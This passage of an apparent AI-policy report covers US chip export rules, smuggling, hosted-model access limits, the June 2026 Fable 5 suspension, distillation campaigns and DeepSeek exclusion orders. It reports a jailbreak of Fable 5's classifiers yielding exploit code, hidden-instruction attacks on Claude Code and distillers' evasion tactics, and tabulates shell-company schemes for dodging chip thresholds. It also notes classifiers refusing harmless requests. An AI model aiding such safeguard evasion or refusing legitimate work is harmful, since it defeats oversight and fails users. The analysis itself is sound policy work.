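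The main exemption from the data-centre rule is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the seller must report the customer and the amount to BIS. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten notes, the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. Compliance will also be hard to check because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. An operator relying on the exemption would therefore need evidence of what its customer runs.

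The same rule restricts a third way of getting advanced chips, which is to design them and have a foreign factory make them. Factories now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. This will affect some companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so any that BIS has not already approved will face immediate disruption.

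### An example with 900 chips

Suppose a Norwegian company has two data centres joined by a fast network. A software firm in Dublin, whose ultimate parent company is in China, wants to rent 900 H100s, 500 at one site and 400 at the other.

The first site would provide about 7.9 million TPP and the second about 6.3 million, so neither exceeds the threshold alone. But the sites are linked, so they count together, and their total of 900 × 15,832, or about 14.2 million, does exceed it. If the Norwegian company is buying the chips for this customer, the chip seller needs a licence. If the chips are already installed, the Norwegian company needs one. Norway is not among the five added countries, and the Dublin address makes no difference once someone has traced the parent company.

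The parent might try to hide the rental by splitting it among shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. The table compares a few ways to arrange the same 900 chips.

| Arrangement | What a provider sees | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|
| One subsidiary at two linked sites | 14.2 million TPP for one customer | Adding up use across the sites and tracing the parent |
| Three shell companies at one provider | Three customers with 4.7 million each | Comparing owners, payments and staff logins |
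| Three shell companies at three unlinked providers | One customer with 4.7 million | Comparing the customer records of all three providers |
| An independent firm that trains models for the parent | 14.2 million for an apparently allowed customer | Asking who will receive the trained model |

A careful provider has a fair chance of spotting the second arrangement, because three supposedly unrelated firms would probably share a bank account, a director or an engineer. In the third, none of the providers could see the pattern. A chip maker that supplies all of them might see it if it keeps the names and compares them, since it now has to collect information about each provider's customer checks. The monthly reports to BIS would not help in Norway, because they cover only the five added countries.

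The third arrangement may not require shell companies. The threshold applies to one data centre or to linked ones, so a barred company could openly rent 300 chips from each of three unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at each. Training one large model on chips spread out like this would be harder. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might become "linked", but the providers might never find out. BIS could close this gap by counting everything a barred company rents anywhere, but it would need a shared register of customers, which providers would be reluctant to join because it could reveal their clients to competitors.

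### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. That rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries and territories would have been largely exempt. Many other countries could have received chips up to a national cap, and BIS would usually have refused applications for the most sensitive countries. A buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the two are not directly comparable because the old limit applied to chips shipped to any one recipient, while the new one applies to the access a data centre gives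 to barred companies.

The new rule does not replace two parts of the Diffusion Rule. The first was a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Without it, no US export control is written specifically for model weights. A developer could place a copy of its best model in a foreign data centre without the licence that the Diffusion Rule would have required, even if the chips running it needed an export licence.

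Under the second part, data-centre companies that wanted a general authorisation instead of separate licences would have had to meet detailed security standards. The largest American and allied operators would also have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries and give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between certain countries, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. The November rule requires data centres to find out who rents their chips, but it covers the protection of what is on those chips in much less detail. A data centre with weak security would therefore satisfy the rule if its customers were honest.

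BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Some of the rule's ideas survived in negotiated deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says that the administration applied many of the same customer checks and conditions to particular countries or cases.

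### Evidence on smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the law and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He said the leak came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

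Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. People familiar with the matter said it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth to go to China, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of this and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

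There has been no finding against Megaspeed, but its case shows how slowly a seller's own checks can work. Huang became aware of a federal investigation into the company "sometime in 2024", but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until the summer of 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). By then, some attempts to inspect Megaspeed's shipments had been blocked. Under the new rule, a data centre that withheld customer information would trigger the presumption of knowledge straight away.

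Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated from public evidence that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the smuggled chips that are discovered may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these fell far short of what its developers needed for training.

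Sales records are another source, but they are easy to misread. Fedasiuk points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 despite having no major AI developer. However, Nvidia assigns revenue by billing location, and it has said that it ships most of the products billed to Singapore elsewhere. The figure is a good reason to ask where the chips went, but it doesn't show how many were smuggled.

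Rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, estimated in October 2026, before the new rule, that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. In one prominent example, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to Fedasiuk, who cites the White House.

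In one large smuggling case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about the goods and their destination. Cases like this show that smuggling is organised and profitable. They are a poor guide to its total size, because they include only the schemes that investigators find.

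BIS also has few people to carry out inspections. According to the Center for a New American Security, the agency had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Singapore alone has more than 70 data centres, so visiting one a week would take an officer well over a year, and an operator could move its servers the day after a visit. Governments in the region could do some of this work. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The article also says that the US may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

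Small quantities of chips will probably escape all of these checks. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* describes a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. CNBC linked the company's technology to Iranian surveillance of US military bases. Nvidia had lawfully sold A800s to Chinese customers until 2023, and the purchase date of these chips was unclear. Sixteen A800s are less than 1% of the new rule's threshold.

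### Location checks built into chips

Inspectors would have an easier job if a chip could report where it was. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside and sends it back. The server measures the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

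d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice longer, because light is slower in fibre-optic cable.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another machine. A slow reply could mean smuggling or just a congested network. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so the check is useful only if someone follows up when a chip stops replying.

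This could conflict with other security requirements. In the strictest design for protecting model weights, described earlier, the network has no outside connections, so its chips could not respond to a server in another building. The operator would need a trusted server inside the isolated network, or an exemption and regular visits from an inspector.

Location checks also don't stop barred companies from using chips remotely, because a chip rented in Malaysia will correctly register as being in Malaysia. The checks would help most against the kind of diverted shipments that senators suspect Megaspeed of. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that lets customers locate their own chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

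Two bipartisan bills would add to the controls, but neither has passed. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law and make sellers report suspected diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block certain chip sales. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted in The Straits Times, expects the annual defence bill due in December to require chip tracking.

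Checks built into new chips would not cover the many already sold, although a firmware update might add the checks to chip models with suitable cryptographic keys. Opponents worry that any feature for tracking chips could give hackers a way in or deter foreign buyers. Both risks are much smaller for a check that only signs a message than for a remote off-switch, so a law should treat the two separately.

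### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

BIS is claiming a power it used to say it lacked. Its published advice was that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It held this position for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Fedasiuk says Commerce Department lawyers considered the question in the mid-2000s and concluded that the department had no authority to require licences for providing computing capacity.

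The House seemed to agree that the law needed changing. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted hardware over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The Senate has not passed it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute.

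The argument for the rule is that it controls hardware. BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods, and a seller who ships chips for a prohibited use is clearly exporting something. BIS's case seems stronger for such shipments than for an operator that already owns its chips and accepts a new customer, since then neither the chips nor their owner changes. WilmerHale could not find the specific prohibition behind the 90-day licence for existing services.

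BIS encourages companies that broke the 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". If a company that relied on the old advice reports itself, it might reduce its penalty, but it would also concede BIS's reading of the law.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. If a court narrowed the rule, the sellers' duties would be the part most likely to survive. Operators might then be free of the rule for chips they already hold, but they would still have to satisfy a seller to buy more.

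### Slowing barred developers or helping their suppliers

Chinese developers say the new rule will hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. According to the Wall Street Journal report, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of computing power had already slowed their research. DeepSeek had restricted its chatbot to free up capacity for training. Bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance chips that a Singapore cloud company would rent to ByteDance.

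China's own chip makers cannot quickly replace the computing power its developers lose. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than customers want, and US controls on chip-making equipment limit how fast it can expand production. One of China's largest data centres, filled with Huawei chips, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest in the US.

Huang and other critics argue that China should remain dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to buy from Huawei and help it improve. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei hardware. Past controls have also had less effect than expected. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Huawei released a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit the controls were supposed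 to enforce.

Supporters of export controls reply that China had decided to build its own chips anyway. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says its leaders intend to steal the technology, build it, or both. If so, selling to China would give its developers more computing power now without making its government any less determined to replace Nvidia. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could make Chinese companies work harder on domestic chips but does not expect quick results.

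On this evidence, the controls probably slow Chinese developers for the next few years but strengthen Huawei over a longer period. A government that expects the lead in AI to be decided in the next two or three years, rather than over decades, will value the delay more and has less reason to worry about Huawei.

When export policy is inconsistent, Chinese developers gain from any chips that arrive while sales are open, and each reversal gives them another reason to switch to Huawei. The Trump administration approved some sales of H200 chips to China, but Nvidia says it is no longer shipping them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder.

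Other countries bear some of the cost of these restrictions. Garcia Herrero notes that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, so data centres there may lose their main customers, and analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most. An operator in Johor that has borrowed heavily to build for Chinese clients must now find other customers, obtain a US licence, or risk using a reseller that does not disclose its customers.

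## Limiting who can use or copy a model

Someone who wants to misuse advanced AI can open an account with a developer and ask its model for help, train their own model on its answers, or download a model whose weights are already public. They may not need to buy chips or steal weights. The developer has the most control over requests to its own model and almost none over models that people have downloaded.

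### Controls on hosted models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers receives every request and can refuse any of them. It can check who its customers are, offer the model's riskiest abilities only to some of them, and watch accounts for misuse.

Identity checks range from confirming an email address to examining a company's registration and owners. They work less well when the customer has users of its own. If the benefits chatbot ran on a hosted model, the model's developer would see only requests from the vendor's account, not which claimant typed them. A contract could require the vendor to keep records of its users, but a reseller that wants to hide its users could sign the same contract.

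Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of tiered access. Both came out on 9 June 2026 and share the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests and answers that appear to seek or give help with hacking.

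Classifiers make mistakes, and users find ways around them, known as jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. As a result, the classifiers also refuse some reasonable requests from programmers and defenders. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one.

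Account monitoring is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. It requires records, so Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. A hospital that needs its questions deleted immediately could not use the model on those terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini.

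Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so a usage limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many honest customers. A developer has a better chance of stopping one if it looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or nearly identical questions. The reports cover only the campaigns that developers noticed, so they do not show the share of misuse that monitoring catches.

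### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government tried to control access to them through export law. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

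The letter arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic cut off all users to comply. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking which country users connected from would not have been enough. The export rules do not count US citizens and lawful residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or immigration status. For a product like the benefits chatbot, the vendor would have had to collect that proof from every claimant.

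The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order did not keep the reported ability from anyone, because it did not cover those other models.

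Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach foreign military intelligence.

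Both provisions apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. For a foreign national in the US, it counts only if the developer "releases" technology or source code to them. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS's opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also suggest that this kind of access is not an export.

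Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users' ability to copy a model's abilities through distillation is a weak reason to treat access as release. Someone can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the US as an export. The order's breadth is another difficulty, because the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered everyone from Canadians to Anthropic's own engineers.

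An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The head of BIS later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

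The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, and why a rule should define in advance which findings justify doing so. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on added ability. Regulators could use such a scale, but they should do some of the scoring themselves, because developers benefit from low scores.

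### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong model called the teacher answers a large number of questions, and a developer trains another model, the student, to give the same answers. For each answer, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(next word | question and answer so far)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the word the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave that word a probability of 10%, it adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds only about 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student comes to write as the teacher would.

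Developers often distill their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. They can train the small model (the student) on the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) gave to every possible next word. An outsider usually gets only the words and therefore needs more answers. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer, so many developers hide it.

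A distiller avoids much of the expensive research into how to get good answers, but still needs a reasonably good base model and the chips to train it. The student model also learns mainly from the kinds of question the distiller asked, so a student trained on a teacher's programming answers may remain poor at chemistry.

A student model trained by distillation may not learn the teacher model's safety behavior. The teacher's filters are separate programs, so distillation does not copy them, and if the distiller never asks a dangerous question, the training data will contain no refusals for the student to learn from. Anthropic argues that models made through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safety guardrails, according to Fox News. The student's developer could add its own guardrails, but the teacher's developer cannot make it do so.

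### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from US models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies claim distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table combines CyberScoop's account with The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

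| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of queries to 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate the coding tool Claude Code with hidden instructions |
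| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extraction of billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies created fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details. They also got around geographic restrictions by using a grey market of relay services, known as transfer stations. If a developer blocked one route, the system automatically switched to another. In some prompts, the companies tried to recover hidden reasoning by asking a model to imagine and describe how it had reached an answer it had already given. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

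The agencies advise developers to build systems that detect these patterns and to share their findings with each other, cloud companies and resellers. Sharing is probably the most useful measure, since a campaign spread over five services may look harmless to each provider. Sharing faces the same commercial obstacle as a shared register of chip customers.

The agencies also suggest secretly making subtle changes to the answers given to suspected distillers, which would spoil their training data, though distillers might detect the changes by sending the same question through several accounts. The Next Web objects that honest customers wrongly under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest customers, about ten of every eleven flagged accounts would be honest.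 If one belonged to the hospital, the altered answers could harm a patient. A hospital's contract should therefore forbid silent changes to answers and require the host to suspend a suspect account openly.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In July, Moonshot said that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.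 The US agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses, but complain about its scale, the concealment, and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking either side's claims. The best evidence would be the US developers' account logs and the Chinese developers' training data, but neither is public. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, before the advisory, researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence against Kimi K3.

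The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That would be enough time to collect examples for a last round of fine-tuning, but it can hardly account for most of what K3 can do. Older Claude models could have contributed more, since Anthropic linked 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February, months before Fable 5 existed.

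The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". US officials have threatened sanctions and trade restrictions, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plans in the spring would frighten Chinese developers.

### Open-weight models after publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up all the controls it would have by hosting the model. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by suspending Fable 5 and adding a classifier. The publisher of an open-weight model could release a corrected version, but attackers would still have the old one. They could also fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

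Publishing a model also makes legal controls much less effective. US export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, so they may not cover a published model. The repealed control on weights covered only closed models. A government can still keep a model out of its own systems, as the US did with DeepSeek's products in July, but that doesn't affect copies elsewhere. A duty on the developer therefore has to apply before publication. It could require the developer to test the model without its filters and after hostile fine-tuning, since attackers will use it that way. It could also require a few months of hosted access first, so that serious problems emerge while the developer can still withdraw the model.

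Running the largest open-weight models takes more than an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and few amateurs own that many. But a criminal group could rent them, and a barred company could do the same and stay well below the US threshold of about 758 chips.

Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. Many of the poisoning experiments described earlier needed models that researchers could retrain themselves. Buyers can run a model without sending their data to anyone, and no supplier or government can switch it off. On 12 June, companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it in a single evening, while a company running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected.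 Many companies also prefer cheaper Chinese models to more powerful American ones. In July, dozens of US start-ups urged the government to be cautious about banning or strictly limiting foreign models, according to The Straits Times.

### How long access limits can keep an ability scarce

Limits on a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability from malicious actors only until an open-weight model has the same ability. Estimates of how long that takes are rough. For cyber abilities, the gap is now narrower than the six to ten months that the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025. etnet's *異動股｜智譜挫12％MiniMax跌半成，國產大模型同業集體技術大躍進* reports that Kimi K3 may have reduced the US lead over Chinese AI, which observers had thought was more than half a year. It is reasonable to plan for a gap of several months, probably not much more than half a year.

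If others take six months to match a model's dangerous ability, a developer that restricts the ability from the day of release gives defenders up to six months' head start. Adding the restriction two months late leaves them at most four months. Distillation can help others catch up sooner, so developers have reason to resist it even if no defence stops it completely.

Delaying attackers by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic's partners can use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in important software and fix them before attackers have an equally capable model. The delay is much less useful for abilities that defenders cannot prepare for so quickly, such as help with making a biological weapon.

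Strict access limits make the most sense for the first models with a new dangerous ability. Once open models have the same ability, identity checks and broad classifiers mostly inconvenience honest customers, though the developer still has reason to watch for attempts to distill any abilities of its newest model that open models lack.

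## Excluding a supplier

The US government can keep a company's products out of federal systems even if they perform well. An exclusion order saves each agency from investigating the same supplier, but it also gives officials a way to punish a company. In 2026 the government used its main exclusion law against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it distrusts, and Anthropic, an American developer that refused the government's contract terms.

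### How the 2018 Act works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of an order the year before that told federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's security products, according to Mondaq. The Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which brings together several agencies under a chair from the White House budget office. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* lays down most of the procedure:

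1. The council recommends that agencies stop buying a product, remove it from their systems, or both. It has to summarise the risk and explain why a less intrusive measure would not be enough.
2. The council sends the supplier a confidential notice with its criteria and as much of the evidence as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to object.
3. Three officials consider the recommendation and the reply. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most secret systems.
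4. An official who issues an order notifies the supplier and Congress, and reviews the order at least once a year. Agencies have to comply, though they can ask for an exception.
5. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

If all three officials issue orders, the exclusion can cover the whole government, and purchasing officials drop the supplier from shared catalogues. The Act does not allow an order based solely on foreign ownership, so the council needs other evidence of risk. Outsiders may never see that evidence; the first order under the Act, in 2025, excluded the Swiss company Acronis from intelligence agencies without giving reasons.

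Under section 4713 of the same title, a single agency can also act without the council. The supplier ordinarily gets a similar chance to reply, but in urgent cases that chance comes later.

| | Council's procedure | One agency, ordinary | One agency, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The council | The agency's heads of purchasing and IT | The same two officials |
| Who decides | Up to three officials, each for their own area | The head of the agency | The head of the agency |
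| Supplier's reply | 30 days, before any order | 30 days, before the decision | Can come after the decision |
| What it covers | New purchases and products already in use | The agency's purchases, including subcontracts | The same, if the agency acts within 60 days |
| Notice to Congress | When the official issues the order | Before the agency acts | Within seven days of acting |

An agency that uses the urgent procedure must complete the postponed steps as soon as practicable. By then it has already committed itself, so the supplier's reply may have less influence. The supplier cannot use the ordinary complaint procedures for federal contracts. According to Inside Government Contracts (2019), it can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit. Agencies' power to exclude suppliers on their own expires at the end of 2033.

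### The DeepSeek orders

All three officials have issued orders against DeepSeek. Only the civilian order, from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, includes reasons. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the department's main concern was that DeepSeek collects users' information and sends their questions and the model's answers to servers in China, where the government can demand them. The department also cited security flaws that forensic analysts had found and the risk of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers.

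These grounds apply much more to DeepSeek's own app than to its open-weight models. An agency that runs a downloaded model on an isolated server sends no data to China, but it still risks a hidden backdoor and bad answers, which any model can give. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to other Chinese and American models.

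The three orders differ in what they cover. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the defence and intelligence orders cover products and services from DeepSeek and its affiliates, while the civilian order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Civilian agencies therefore face a broader ban than intelligence agencies, even though a compromised supplier could do more harm to an intelligence agency. No reasons have been published for the defence and intelligence orders, so it is hard to tell whether this difference was deliberate.

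Even the civilian order is unclear about third-party products. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the order's two main instructions. The instruction on new purchases names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, and only the instruction on removal mentions third-party products. Wiley nonetheless tells contractors to look for and report both DeepSeek's products and third-party ones. This is safer because an agency would have little reason to buy a product that it must immediately remove.

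MeriTalk and Wiley date the civilian order to 24 July 2026, while CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October. If the July date is right, the order had already been in force for 88 days, and a vendor that relied on the Federal Register would have had no warning. The Acronis order also took effect about two months before publication. DeepSeek itself would probably not have been surprised, because the Act requires the council to notify a supplier before any order. Contractors should record the effective and publication dates from the order itself, because an auditor may ask when the ban began and when they could have known about it.

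Congress has also acted directly, through the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, which requires the Defense Department to keep out AI from DeepSeek, its backer High-Flyer, and certain other developers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A separate provision, summarised by the legislation database ETO AGORA, covers the DeepSeek app on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. A statutory ban can cover a whole class of developers without a separate investigation of each, but the developers don't get 30 days to reply, and only Congress can repeal the ban.

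### A subcontractor's fine-tuned model

Suppose the benefits agency is a federal civilian agency, and its chatbot vendor pays a subcontractor for a tool that translates claimants' letters. On Thursday 5 November 2026, the subcontractor tells the vendor that the tool runs on a model it fine-tuned from DeepSeek's published weights.

The vendor first checks its contract for a clause on exclusion orders. The interim rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (DoD, GSA, and NASA, 2023) brought these orders into federal contracts, usually through clause 52.204-30. Wiley says newer contracts may use clause 52.240-91 instead. If the contract includes either clause, the vendor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers, including through subcontractors.

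Clause 52.204-30 limits this inquiry to information the company already has and does not require an audit. A careful vendor would go further and ask every subcontractor for the name and version of its base model, check the lineage entries in any AI bill of materials, and search its own servers for DeepSeek's files. The same subcontractor may have used the model in products other than the translation tool.

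The vendor has three business days from identifying the product to report it, so its deadline is Tuesday 10 November. It should report what it knows by then, even if the subcontractor is still looking for its training records. A fuller account of what the vendor has done about the problem is due within ten business days of the first report. If the vendor first reports on 10 November, the fuller account is due by 25 November, since Veterans Day on 11 November is not a business day.

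Removing the model takes time because the subcontractor has to choose another base model, fine-tune it on the same letters, and test the translations again, since a different model will make different mistakes. It also has to delete the old weights from backup servers, or the tool could switch back to them after a failure. In the meantime, the agency may need human translators. The agency could ask for an exception, but CyberScoop reports that agencies must apply 60 days ahead and show a "compelling justification". An exception requested on 5 November could not take effect before 4 January.

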